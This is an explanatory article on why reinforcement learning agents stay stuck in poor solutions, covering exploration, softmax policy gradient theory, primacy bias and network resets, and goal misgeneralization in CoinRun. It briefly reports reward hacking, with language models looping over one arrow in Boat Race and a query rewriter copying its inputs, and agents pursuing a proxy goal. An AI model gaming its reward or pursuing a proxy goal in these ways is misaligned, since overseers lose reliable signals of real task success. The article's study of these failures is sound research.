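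The agents had learned to stay on squares they had already found to be safe until time ran out. They typically never left the path during the last 16 million of 20 million training steps, so they count as trapped on that budget. High policy entropy, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its choices, does not guarantee that an agent is exploring. These agents' entropy stayed high because they moved at random within the safe area.

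Adding either of two bonuses for novelty let the networks with memory succeed in 13% to 59% of attempts despite the penalty. One bonus added only about a third as much reward per step as the penalty subtracted, so it did not need to outweigh the penalty to work. A network without memory stayed at 0% to 1%, because an agent can't benefit from finding the path if it can't remember it.

Easy rewards can trap language models too. *SAGE* (2025) describes a model trained to rewrite search queries. The search engine already handled the original queries well, so the model learned to copy them. The remedy was a penalty for exact copies and a prompt that encouraged new wording.

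In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) describe an experiment where more exploration did not help. They trained language models of four sizes on Boat Race, a grid game meant to encourage laps of a track by rewarding agents for crossing arrows in the right direction. The models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. A small bonus for randomness did not stop this, and a larger one made the models' output incoherent.

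Çağatan and Zhao describe this as a failure of exploration, but their scores suggest another cause. Even if a model had discovered laps, the training reward would have given it little incentive to prefer them. The loop earned about 22 points of that reward, while a much larger model that completed laps without any training on the game earned only 24. On a hidden measure of actual progress, the loop scored about 0 and the laps 48.

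## How long escape takes in problems small enough to calculate

Experiments with games can show that an agent kept a wrong solution for 20 million steps, but not whether it would have escaped after 20 billion. In some much smaller problems, researchers can calculate how long escape takes. Several of the agents in these problems are certain to escape eventually, but could take longer than anyone would train them.

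### A chain with its reward at the end

*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a problem called deep-sea exploration. An agent starts in the top left corner of a grid with N rows and N columns. On each step it moves down one row and either left or right, so every episode lasts N steps. A chest lies in the bottom right corner, and the agent can open it only by going right every time. It holds either treasure worth 1 point or a bomb worth −1 point, and its contents never change. Each step to the right along this route subtracts 0.01/N from the return, or 0.01 over the whole trip. If the chest holds treasure, the best return is 0.99, while an agent that always goes left gets 0.

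An agent that moves at random opens the chest with probability (1/2)ᴺ per episode, so it needs 2ᴺ episodes on average. The third column below converts this into time, assuming 66,560 steps a second, the combined speed of Agent57's 256 parallel copies.

| N | Average episodes with random moves | Time needed | Most episodes needed by an optimistic agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.15 seconds | 10 |
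| 20 | 1,048,576 | 5 minutes | 20 |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 21 years | 40 |

Doubling the training budget lets the random agent cope with a chain just one step longer. (For N = 50, the paper puts the average at over a quintillion episodes, but 2⁵⁰ is about 1.1 quadrillion.)

A learning agent can do even worse than a random one, because it learns that moving right is penalized. Suppose an ε-greedy agent already prefers left in every cell and acts at random 10% of the time. It then moves right on only 5% of steps, so completing a chain of 10 steps to the right takes 20¹⁰ episodes on average, or about 10 trillion.

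The last column shows that the problem is easy for an agent that explores deliberately. The agent only has to learn which action moves it right in each cell, since this differs from cell to cell. An optimistic agent assumes that the chest holds treasure until it finds out otherwise, so it goes right wherever it knows how and guesses in each new cell. It learns the correct action even from a wrong guess, so it learns at least one more cell per episode.

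Osband and colleagues' own method works similarly but is easier to combine with neural networks. Before each episode, the agent draws one plausible set of value estimates at random and follows it for the whole episode. About half of these draws include treasure, so the agent should find the best policy within about 2N episodes. A bonus for immediate information is not enough, because once the agent knows which action means "right" in the first cell, going right there slightly reduces its reward and teaches it nothing until the next step, so the agent stops going right.

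A2C's failure on only the largest level of DeceptiCoins fits this pattern, since that level had the longest path to the better coins.

### When the exact gradient favours the wrong action

The agent in the chain lacks experience of the reward. A different obstacle can hold up policy gradient methods, such as A2C, A3C and PPO, even when the agent knows every reward exactly. These methods adjust the policy in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest.

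These methods usually give each action a score and convert the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax:

probability of an action = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all actions

In a bandit problem, where each choice stands alone, one update changes each score as follows:

change in score = η × probability × (reward − average reward)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the update. The change in an action's score is proportional to the action's probability, so the score of a rare action hardly changes, however good the action is.

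Suppose there are three actions with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and the agent takes the second-best action 98% of the time. Its average reward is 0.893. With a learning rate of 1, a single update has these effects:

| Action | Reward | Probability | Reward minus average | Change in score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 0.01 | 0.107 | +0.00107 | 0.00994 |
| Second-best | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.007 | +0.00686 | 0.98020 |
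| Worst | 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.793 | −0.00793 | 0.00986 |

The best action's score rises, but the second-best action's rises more than six times as much. Probabilities depend on the differences between scores, so the best action becomes less likely. This happens even though the gradient is exact. The average reward still improves slightly, to 0.8931, because the agent takes the worst action less often.

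The worst action causes this effect by pulling the average reward below 0.9, which makes the second-best action better than average. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) uses the same three rewards as an example. The best action starts to recover for good once it is at least four times as likely as the worst one, but by then it may be very rare.

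The researchers simulated two starting points with a learning rate of 0.4. Both gave the worst action a probability of 94%. When the best action started at 5% and the second-best at 1%, the policy was close to the best policy after 100 updates. With those two probabilities swapped, the policy first moved towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 updates to get away from it. In another simulation, with five actions, the policy stayed near a wrong action for about 8 million updates.

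A simpler case shows where such numbers come from. With only two actions, worth 1 and 0.9, and the same learning rate, the update rule gives these escape times:

| Starting probability of the best action | Updates until it is as likely as the other |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,350 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 125,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 12.5 million |

Escape time is roughly inversely proportional to the best action's starting probability. Mei, Xiao and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*. For any learning rate up to 1, some starting policies need at least C / (gap × starting probability of the best action) updates to escape, where the gap is the difference in reward between the two best actions and C is a positive constant. They call this effect a "softmax gravity well".

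### Certain to escape, but not soon

Despite these delays, the agent does escape in the end. The 2020 convergence paper by Mei and colleagues includes a proof that softmax policy gradient with exact gradients always reaches the best policy in a bandit problem with rewards between 0 and 1. With a learning rate of 0.4, the shortfall in reward after t updates is at most

5 / (c² × t)

where c is the lowest probability that the best action has at any point in training. If the agent starts with three equally likely actions, c is at least 1/3, and 900 updates guarantee a shortfall of 0.05 or less. If the best action's probability ever drops to 0.01, the guarantee takes a million updates.

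A similar theorem covers problems with many situations, or states, but it assumes that training episodes can begin in any state. It does not apply to the deep-sea problem, where the agent always begins in the same corner.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, showed how long the wait can be even when that assumption holds. They constructed a problem in which the number of updates is at least

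(c₁/η) × |S|^(2^(c₂/(1−γ)))

Here |S| is the number of states, γ is the discount factor, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The exponent itself grows exponentially with 1/(1−γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead the agent looks. The formula describes the time needed to bring the average shortfall per state down to 0.07, with rewards between −1 and 1.

The conditions favor the agent, which computes exact gradients, begins episodes in every state equally often, and starts with equal probabilities for all actions. No state has more than three actions. The theorem requires a discount factor γ above 0.96, a learning rate below (1−γ)²/5, and a number of states at least proportional to 1/(1−γ)⁶.

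The problem is a chain of key states, each with many helper states attached. The first two key states each take at least |S|/η updates to learn. After that, each key state takes at least roughly as long as the one two places before it, raised to the power of 1.5. If the first took 1,000 updates, the third would take about 32,000, the fifth 5.6 million, the seventh 13 billion and the ninth 1.5 quadrillion. The softmax calculation suggests that delays compound because the right action in a later state can look worse than it is until the agent learns an earlier state. The agent therefore becomes less and less likely to choose that action, and the less likely it is, the longer recovery takes.

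Li and colleagues do not give the values of c₁ and c₂, so their formula cannot predict the training time for a particular game. The formula also describes a problem built to be hard, and many problems with long horizons may be much easier. Still, it rules out a general guarantee that softmax policy gradient will finish in a reasonable time if it has exact gradients and covers every state.

### Updates that commit too fast

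The natural policy gradient removes the probability factor that causes the delay. In a bandit problem with known rewards, it raises each action's score by η times that action's reward. In the three-action example, the best action's score gains on the others from the first update, and the shortfall shrinks exponentially. In problems with many states, the number of updates that guarantees a given accuracy doesn't depend on the number of states.

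These advantages depend on knowing the reward of every action. An agent that learns by trial and error receives only the reward of the action it took. The sampled version of the natural gradient divides that reward by the action's probability, which makes the estimate correct on average. The score of the chosen action rises by η × reward / probability, and the other scores stay the same. If all rewards are positive, choosing an action always makes it more likely to be chosen again.

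Suppose an agent chooses between two actions worth 1 and 0.9, with equal starting probabilities and a learning rate of 1. If it chooses the worse action first, that action's probability jumps from 50% to 86%. If it keeps choosing that action, the probability rises to 95%, then 98%, then 99%. The chance that the agent chooses the worse action first and never tries the other is the product of these probabilities at every step, which is about 39%.

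Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, measure this danger with a "committal rate". Imagine forcing the agent to take the same action a on every step. The committal rate of a is the largest power α for which the total probability of all other actions shrinks at least as fast as 1/tᵅ. (If there is no largest power, the rate is infinite.)

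Researchers have proved that an algorithm which learns from its own choices can be certain of reaching the best action only if the committal rate of every inferior action is at most 1. An action's committal rate is how fast the chance of trying something else shrinks while the agent keeps repeating that action. At a rate of 1, the chance shrinks like 1/t, where t is the number of steps. These chances add up without limit (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), so the agent will eventually try another action. At a rate of 2, the chance shrinks like 1/t², the chances add up to a finite total, and the agent may never try another action. The committal rate is exactly 1 for ordinary softmax policy gradient and infinite for natural policy gradient.

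| Method | Known rewards | Learning from its own choices |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax policy gradient | Reaches the best action, with a shortfall of order 1/t | Reaches the best action |
| Natural policy gradient | Reaches the best action exponentially fast | May settle on a wrong action forever |

A low committal rate is necessary but not sufficient, since an update rule that never changes the policy has a rate of zero and learns nothing. Without outside information about which action is best, an algorithm of the kind studied can be certain of reaching the best action or have a chance of converging faster than 1/t, but not both.

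A simple way to keep the speed is to train several agents with different random seeds and use the best one. If half of all runs fail, the chance that ten independent runs all fail is about 1 in 1,000. Mei and colleagues suggest that such failures explain why PPO, which derives from the natural gradient, is so sensitive to its random seed. That seems plausible, but PPO also limits the size of each update and usually compares rewards with a baseline, which is an estimate of the expected return. Mei and colleagues also show that a well-chosen baseline can make the sampled natural gradient safe. Their theory also assumes that each action always gives the same reward.

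### Keeping rare actions alive

Entropy regularisation tackles the slow escape directly. It adds to each action's reward a bonus of −τ × log(probability), where τ sets the strength. An action with a probability of 0.01 gets a bonus of 0.92 when τ is 0.2, while one with a probability of 0.98 gets only 0.004. Repeating the earlier three-action update with this bonus changes the result:

| Action | Change without bonus | Change with τ = 0.02 | Change with τ = 0.2 |
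|---|---|---|---|
| Best | +0.00107 | +0.00197 | +0.01006 |
| Second-best | +0.00686 | +0.00506 | −0.01111 |
| Worst | −0.00793 | −0.00703 | +0.00106 |

With a bonus of strength τ = 0.2, the best action immediately becomes more likely. In their 2020 convergence paper, Mei and colleagues prove that policy gradient with the bonus converges exponentially fast. The τ = 0.2 bonus made convergence much faster in the five-action problem where the policy had spent 8 million updates near a wrong action.

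But the agent now converges to the policy that maximizes reward plus bonus rather than reward alone. With τ = 0.2, that policy takes the best action only 62% of the time and the second-best 37%, for an average reward of 0.956. Lowering τ to 0.02 raises the best action's share to 99.3%, but the bonus is then too weak to reverse the update in the table, so the best action still becomes less likely at first.

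Mei and colleagues proved that starting with a strong bonus and switching it off later works in bandit problems. However, the right time to switch depends on the gap between the two best actions, which the agent doesn't know, and their bound on the length of the first stage grows as e^(1/τ). They also tried lowering τ gradually but could prove only partial results.

Entropy regularisation would do little for the agent in the deep-sea problem, because the entropy bonus pushes the agent towards random moves, and random moves still take 2ᴺ episodes. Mei and colleagues note that, in general, the bonus takes no account of what the agent has yet to learn. Entropy still matters a great deal in practice, and its loss is a common problem in training language models.

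*Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* proposes replacing softmax with the "escort transform", which makes each action's probability proportional to the absolute value of its score raised to a power p. The probability factor in the update then becomes probability^(1−1/p). With p = 2, an action with a probability of 0.01 has a factor of 0.1 instead of 0.01, and with p = 1 the factor disappears. In a test with rewards of 0.2, 0.9 and 1, softmax got stuck on a plateau and the escort versions did not. But the proofs and this test use exact gradients, and a faster method can become unsafe when the agent learns from samples, as the natural gradient does.

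### Proofs for agents that learn from samples

*Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proved that ordinary softmax policy gradient, learning from samples, reaches the best action with probability 1 in bandit problems with noisy rewards if the learning rate is constant and small enough. *Small steps no more* (2025) extended the proof to any constant learning rate, provided no two actions have the same average reward.

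The proof first shows that the agent keeps taking at least two actions indefinitely. As an action's probability approaches 1, the updates to its score shrink enough that the agent still takes other actions. The proof then shows that the best action must be among those the agent keeps taking, and that the agent eventually favors it over the others.

A simulation in the paper shows how little this may help in practice. It used four actions with average rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, and each run lasted a million steps. Earlier theory had required a learning rate below about 0.00007 for this problem. With rates of 1 and 10, all ten runs quickly found the best action. With a rate of 100, one run in ten was still far from it at the end, and with a rate of 1,000, three were. Those runs will eventually escape if continued, but the theorem doesn't limit how long that takes.

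*A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) explains one way such delays arise. Suppose two actions are nearly equally good and many others are much worse. As the agent abandons the bad actions, the scores of both good ones rise, but the score that happens to be ahead rises faster. Unless the learning rate is very small, the agent in effect chooses between the two at random. By the time it has stopped taking the bad actions, it may almost never take the better of the two good ones.

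Lattimore proved that, for any training budget above a small minimum, there are problems of this kind in which the agent has a substantial chance of favouring the slightly worse action throughout training. The number of actions such a problem needs grows only with the logarithm of the budget. An agent that behaves this way comes very close to the definition of a trapped agent, although it is certain to escape if training continues without limit.

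To avoid the problem, the learning rate must be no larger than roughly the square of the gap between the two best actions. If the gap is 0.01, the rate must be around 0.0001 or less. With the same gap but only two actions, a rate just below 0.01 would be small enough. These proofs use a continuously updating version of the algorithm, but Lattimore's simulations with ordinary updates show the same behaviour. The problem seems to disappear with only three actions.

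A small learning rate also makes learning slow. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) proves an upper limit on the total reward lost with ordinary updates, but this limit is inversely proportional to the learning rate. The guarantee holds only for small learning rates, a requirement Lattimore calls "disappointing". *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) gives another guarantee of this type, also only for small learning rates.

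### From tables of scores to deep networks

Almost all of these proofs assume that the agent stores a separate score for every action in every state, but in a deep agent, one network computes all the scores. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) notes that the vast majority of practitioners use softmax on top of such a network. The probability factor therefore remains, and deep agents could suffer the same kind of delay.

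But when states share a network, an update in one state also changes the scores in others. This might make a rare action more likely, if the agent learns that it works well in similar states, or it might make the action even rarer. The theorems in this section don't establish which effect is stronger in a particular game.

The guarantees of escape are the least likely to carry over to deep networks. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the result for any constant learning rate to scores that are weighted sums of fixed features. This is a step towards shared networks, but it covers only bandit problems and needs further assumptions about the features and rewards. A deep network also learns its features during training, which was enough to make a worse policy stable in the two-action example from Shi and colleagues.

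The lower bounds are limited in a different way, because they prove very long delays only for certain constructed problems. A deep agent that stops improving at an Atari game may have stopped for another reason. To attribute the plateau to softmax, an experimenter would need evidence that the better action had become rare while its estimated value was still higher. To attribute it to undirected exploration, as in the chain, the experimenter would need evidence that the agent had hardly ever reached the larger reward.

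## An agent damaged by training too hard on its first data

In the deep-sea chain, the agent fails because it hardly ever reaches the treasure. A deep agent can also fail with plenty of useful experience in its replay buffer, if too much training on its first data has damaged its network. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, named this problem after the human tendency to give first impressions too much weight. They define the primacy bias as "a tendency to overfit initial experiences that damages the rest of the learning process". To overfit is to match a limited set of data so closely that predictions about other data get worse. (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, use the term for language models too, with pretraining in the place of the first experiences.)

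The rewards may be perfectly sensible in such a case. The bias comes from the order in which data arrive and from how often the agent trains on each piece. Suppose an agent adds one data point to its buffer on every step, then makes R updates, each on B points that it picks at random from the whole buffer. By step T, it has trained on the point from step i about

R × B × ln(T / i)

times. The logarithm appears because a point's share of the training shrinks as the buffer grows, from 1/i to 1/(i+1) and so on down to 1/T, and these fractions add up to about ln(T/i). For a run of a million steps with B = 256, the formula gives:

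| Step at which the agent collected the point | Uses at 1 update per step | Uses at 32 updates per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,770 | 57,000 |
| 100,000 | 590 | 19,000 |
| 500,000 | 180 | 5,700 |
| 900,000 | 27 | 860 |

Researchers raise the number of updates per step so that agents learn more from limited experience, which is valuable when each step is slow or expensive. But an agent that makes 32 updates per step has made 32,000 updates after only 1,000 steps of experience.

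### 100,000 updates on 100 data points

Nikishin and colleagues used Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for controlling simulated robots, to make a four-legged robot run. SAC trains a critic, which estimates the return of each action, and an actor, which learns to choose actions with high estimates.

By default, SAC makes one update per step. In the experiment, the agent collected 100 data points, then made 100,000 updates on those points alone before ordinary training resumed. With batches of 256, a common size for SAC, this "priming" used each point about 256,000 times, compared with an average of 256 times in an ordinary run of a million steps.

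The primed agent had still not recovered after almost a million new data points. It was trapped for at least that much training, since its training after priming was standard and a network of the same kind can learn this task. Weight decay, a common defence against overfitting that keeps a network's weights small, did not help at any of the eleven strengths that Nikishin and colleagues tried.

No one would train an agent this way in practice, so the result only establishes that damage of this kind is possible.

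### A fresh network with the same data

The second experiment used a more realistic setting. On the same task, a SAC agent that made 9 updates per step performed poorly. Nikishin and colleagues then gave its replay buffer to a new agent with fresh random weights and the same settings. The new agent's return rose rapidly and came close to the best possible. The published curves average 10 runs.

The new agent learned from the failing agent's buffer, so the buffer must have held enough good experience, and the failing agent's problem lay in its network. The coin-collecting agent in the maze has a problem with its buffer instead. Once that buffer has lost the only record of the pile, a fresh network starting with it would also learn to take the coin.

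The old buffer may not have been sufficient by itself, because the new agent also kept collecting its own data, unlike agents trained only on another agent's data. Still, at the start, the buffer was the only difference between the successful agent and the failing one. Training with 9 updates per step did harm when the buffer was nearly empty but no visible harm when it was full, so that many updates is not harmful in itself.

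A similar failure occurred in a task where the agent must swing up a pole and receives a reward only for success. DrQ, an agent that learns from camera images, made no progress even though it had reached the goal in about 2% of its attempts. Comparing an agent's best experience with its learned policy can therefore expose this kind of failure without a second network.

### How resets work

The remedy that Nikishin and colleagues proposed is to reset the network at regular intervals:

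1. Train as usual for a fixed number of steps.
2. Give some or all layers of the network fresh random weights.
3. Keep the replay buffer.
4. Resume ordinary training, with no special catch-up phase.

How much to reset depends on the agent. Every 200,000 steps, SAC's networks were reset completely, and DrQ had the last three of its seven layers reset. For SPR, an agent that learns Atari games from only 100,000 steps of play, just the last of five layers was reset every 20,000 steps. Resetting SPR's whole network noticeably lowered its score, probably because its earlier layers would have needed too long to relearn how to interpret the screen.

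Performance drops after each reset but can return within a few thousand steps. At 32 updates per step, 3,000 steps amount to 96,000 updates, nearly as many as in the priming experiment. But the reset network trains on at least 200,000 varied data points, so it uses each about 120 times, compared with 256,000 times in that experiment. The buffer is essential to this recovery, as DrQ had to learn almost from scratch when the experimenters emptied its buffer at each reset.

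Returning the layers to the exact weights they started with worked about as well as giving them new ones, so the original weights were not the problem.

### What resets gained

The table below gives interquartile means, which are averages of the middle half of the results. On the Atari scale, 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. The control tasks have a maximum score of 1,000.

| Agent | Tasks | Without resets | With resets | Gain |
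|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | 26 Atari games | 0.380 | 0.478 | 26% |
| SAC | 10 control tasks, from physical measurements | 501 | 656 | 31% |
| DrQ | 19 control tasks, from camera images | 569 | 762 | 34% |

Resets raised SPR's score in 18 of the 26 Atari games but lowered it in the other eight, including Pong, where it fell from 2.1 to −9.0.

Each score in the table comes from the best settings that the experimenters found for that agent, with or without resets. For SAC, the best result without resets came from one update per step, and the best with resets came from nine. Holding the other settings fixed gives a clearer picture:

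| Updates per step | SAC without resets | SAC with resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

At one update per step, resets seem to do more harm than good, though the margins of error overlap. They help by making much heavier training possible. Without them, every increase in training on the same amount of experience made the agent worse. "Training for longer" can therefore mean making more updates on the same data, which caused the damage, or collecting more data from the environment, which failed to repair it within a million steps.

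### Overfitting or runaway estimates

The fresh-network experiment shows that the fault is in the failing agent's network, but not what the fault is. Nikishin and colleagues blamed overfitting. But in their other results, two standard treatments for overfitting made SAC worse, which fits that explanation poorly. Weight decay lowered its score from 501 to 412, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, lowered it to 219.

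Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, proposed a different cause, which is that the critic's estimates grow out of control. Leaving out some details, SAC trains its critic to match the target

target = r + γ × Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, a′ is the action that the current actor would take there, and Q is the critic's own estimate. The agent may never have tried a′ in that situation, so nothing in the buffer corrects the estimate if it is too high. The actor makes this worse, because it learns to prefer whichever actions have the highest estimates, including mistaken ones.

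Small errors of this kind can have large effects. Suppose every step gives a reward of 1 and γ is 0.99, so the correct value is 100. The critic's estimate starts at zero and matches its targets perfectly in each round, but the critic always overestimates the untried action's value by a fixed percentage.

| Error for untried actions | Estimate after 100 rounds | After 200 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
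| None | 63 | 87 | 100 |
| 1% | 99 | 198 | 10,000 |
| 5% | about 1,200 | about 59,000 | grows without limit |

New experience normally limits such errors, because the agent tries the overrated action and observes the actual result, but the agent collects no new experience during priming.

Hussing and colleagues repeated the priming experiment on a task in which a robot finger spins an object. The agent collected 1,000 data points and then made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates on them. With more priming, the agent's value estimates were higher and it took longer to start learning. They argue that overfitting doesn't explain this, mainly because an overfitted critic should at least be accurate on the data it has trained on, but this critic's estimates for those data were far too high.

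They tested their explanation by changing one line of the critic's code. The change divides the list of numbers from the critic's second-to-last stage by its length as a vector, so only the final layer can set the size of the estimates. After 100,000 priming updates, an agent with this change began learning at once, and its estimates were about the right size. If overfitting to the first data had been the main obstacle, this change should have made much less difference.

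The original agents often recovered too, with enough time. The priming damage that Nikishin and colleagues called unrecoverable may therefore depend on the task, or on using only 100 data points instead of 1,000. However, some of the finger-spinning agents remained stuck after the features in their networks had become nearly redundant.

The estimates also diverged without any priming. When SAC agents with 32 updates per step learned to make a humanoid robot run, this happened at arbitrary points in training. The name "primacy bias" fits this poorly, because the divergence did not always start with the first data. Hussing and colleagues suggest that it depends on how well the data cover the possible situations and actions.

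Even with their fix, resetting the actor improved the agent at 32 updates per step, and resetting both the actor and the critic improved it further. So runaway estimates are a major cause of the damage, but probably not the only one.

*MAD-TD* (Voelcker, Hussing et al., 2024), a later paper with the same two lead authors, measured the errors on untried actions directly. The researchers trained a simulated robot dog to walk, using a critic already modified to prevent its estimates from exploding. They set aside 5% of the data, returned the simulator to those situations and let the current actor choose the next action. The critic was less accurate on the set-aside data than on its training data, which is ordinary overfitting, and even less accurate on the actor's new choices. Replacing 5% of each training batch with a learned model's predictions of the outcomes of such choices kept training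 stable at 8 updates per step without resets.

### A general loss of the ability to learn

Neural networks can also become worse at learning anything new, a problem known as loss of plasticity. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) demonstrated it outside reinforcement learning, where an agent's own choices can't affect the results. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained an image classifier on five types of object, then added five more at a time until it had to recognise 100. At each stage, they compared it with a fresh network trained on the same types. The older network was better at first because of its earlier training. After 40 types it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

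This is a cleaner version of the fresh-network test, because both networks receive the same data throughout. It also rules out runaway value estimates as an explanation, since a classifier doesn't train on its own predictions of future reward.

The same researchers trained a simulated ant to walk with PPO, in an environment that never changed. Over 30 runs, the ant's average return rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million steps it was failing in every episode. PPO discards its data after each round of updates, so repeated training on the first data cannot explain the collapse.

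Most units in the ant's network had become dormant, meaning they were hardly ever active. The proposed remedy, continual backpropagation, gives a tiny fraction of little-used units new random weights on every step. Combined with slight weight decay, it largely prevented the collapse.

The cause is less certain here than in the image experiment. Dohare and colleagues point out that an agent that learns badly also collects less informative data, so the two problems are difficult to separate. One way to separate them would have been to train a fresh network on the failing ant's recent experience, but they did not do this.

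### Which explanation holds up

Two experiments from 2026 measured several of these symptoms in the same agents. In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) carried out 612 training runs with unusually wide networks and no normalization, a setting where training often breaks down. They automatically stopped any run in which the critic's error or value estimates exploded.

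With 16 updates per step, more than three quarters of the units in a simulated cheetah's critic went dormant, but its return kept rising for the full 60,000 steps and its value estimates stayed moderate. With 4 updates per step, a two-legged walker's critic exploded in 31 of 64 runs that differed only in their random seeds. The growth of the value estimates over the first 15,000 steps predicted which runs would fail, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The share of dormant units scored 0.38, so it was no use as a warning. For a simulated ant, value growth scored 0.98 and the share of dormant units scored 0.37.

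This is good evidence that dormant units and runaway estimates are separate problems, and that runaway estimates are the better warning of a sudden breakdown. It is weaker evidence for the second half of the title, because the experimenters stopped each run when its critic exploded and so could not see whether it would have recovered. The finger-spinning agents show that recovery from very high estimates is sometimes possible.

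Dormant units may still do slower damage. Resets improved the cheetah's return in all six pairs of runs, even though its value estimates had not exploded. One cheetah run continued to 200,000 steps and ended below half of its best return, but its value estimates had also grown by then, so either problem could be responsible. Exploding estimates may be rare in smaller networks. None of 24 walker runs with standard-size networks broke down in 40,000 steps, even at 16 updates per step.

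The other experiment used the running four-legged robot again. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained SAC with random noise in its observations. At intervals, they gave the critic new, arbitrary targets and measured how much of its error it could remove in a fixed number of updates. This ability fell most very early in training, as expected from the primacy bias. But under heavy noise, the worst failures came with exploding value estimates, and training did not recover from them. On a humanoid walking task, the estimates did not explode, and the critic's declining ability to learn accompanied smaller drops in performance.

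Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that stable value estimates matter more than avoiding overfitting to early data, at least for SAC in noisy environments. They tested only three tasks, with five seeds for each setting, but their conclusion agrees with the larger experiment.

Overfitting is still a possible explanation. *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) describes a more direct test, which measures the critic's error separately on data of different ages. An agent with a primacy bias should have larger errors on newer data. The paper reports that resets alone did not remove the bias, and recommends also giving older data less weight in training. This is consistent with the first table, because a reset network still trains on a buffer in which the oldest data have the most time to be reused.

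"Primacy bias" probably covers several kinds of damage. Runaway estimates best explain why agents with many updates per step break down suddenly, but they can't explain the ageing image classifier, or why resets help some agents whose estimates are under control. Resets remove a network's faults whatever the cause, so they work in many cases, but their success is poor evidence for any one explanation.

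### Whether newer networks still need resets

If runaway estimates cause most of the damage, a network that keeps its internal numbers within bounds should need resets less. Several newer designs support this. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced SimbaV2, which keeps the network's weights and internal signals at a fixed length. Without resets, its average score on 57 control tasks rose from 0.892 at 2 updates per step to 0.911 at 8. On the hardest tasks, adding resets slightly lowered its performance. Its predecessor, Simba, stopped improving at 1 or 2 updates per step unless it had resets.

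*Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization* (2025) presents another design that trains stably at 5 updates per step without resets. It has about 600,000 parameters, while BRO, a strong agent that uses resets, has about 5 million.

Normalization isn't always enough. In *R2R2* (2026), an agent with layer normalization, which rescales the signals within each layer, scored 0.88 at 20 updates per step, worse than at one update per step. Adding a training objective that makes the network's features less redundant raised the score to 1.10.

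Stabilizing training can also reduce performance. In the walker experiment by Bu and colleagues, 17 of 32 runs exploded without layer normalization, compared with none of 32 with it. But in the pairs where neither run exploded, the normalized agents ended with about a third of the return of the unnormalized ones. Bordne and Biedenkapp found that under noisy observations, resets alone worked better than layer normalization alone or the two combined.

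The best recent designs don't need resets at up to about 8 updates per step on standard control tasks, well below the 32 to 256 at which resets helped the original SAC most.

Voelcker and colleagues point out three drawbacks of resets: a real robot that has just lost its skills may do something expensive or dangerous, the interval between resets needs careful tuning, and the method relies on storing all past experience. Resets also can't help an agent that has found nothing useful by the time they occur. On the robot dog tasks, SAC with resets did no better than a random policy, while the version with the one-line change to its critic learned well with a single update per step. *AltNet* (2025) keeps resets but alternates between two networks to avoid the drop in performance after each reset.

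## Mazes where the goal is almost always in the same place

Resets help an agent that has failed to learn from good experience, but they do nothing for one that collects almost all the reward in training and has still learned the wrong goal. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward.

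In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) changed the game so that the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. They trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, and the agents learned to reach the coin reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

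This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. In a new situation, the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the coin experiment to explain the term.

Running to the end of the level is a proxy goal. The rewards were correct, but the typical situations were biased because the coin was always at the end of the level. On those levels, an agent that runs to the end has zero regret, so longer training would have given it no incentive to change. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) introduces the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for such cases and includes a general proof that training in an ambiguous environment can produce an agent with the wrong goal.

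Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels largely prevented the problem. Agents went for the coin far more often, and raising the percentage helped further. Langosco and colleagues also measured how often agents would hit the coin by accident if it were invisible. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than they would have by chance, so the coin had some influence on them.

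### Levels that separate two goals

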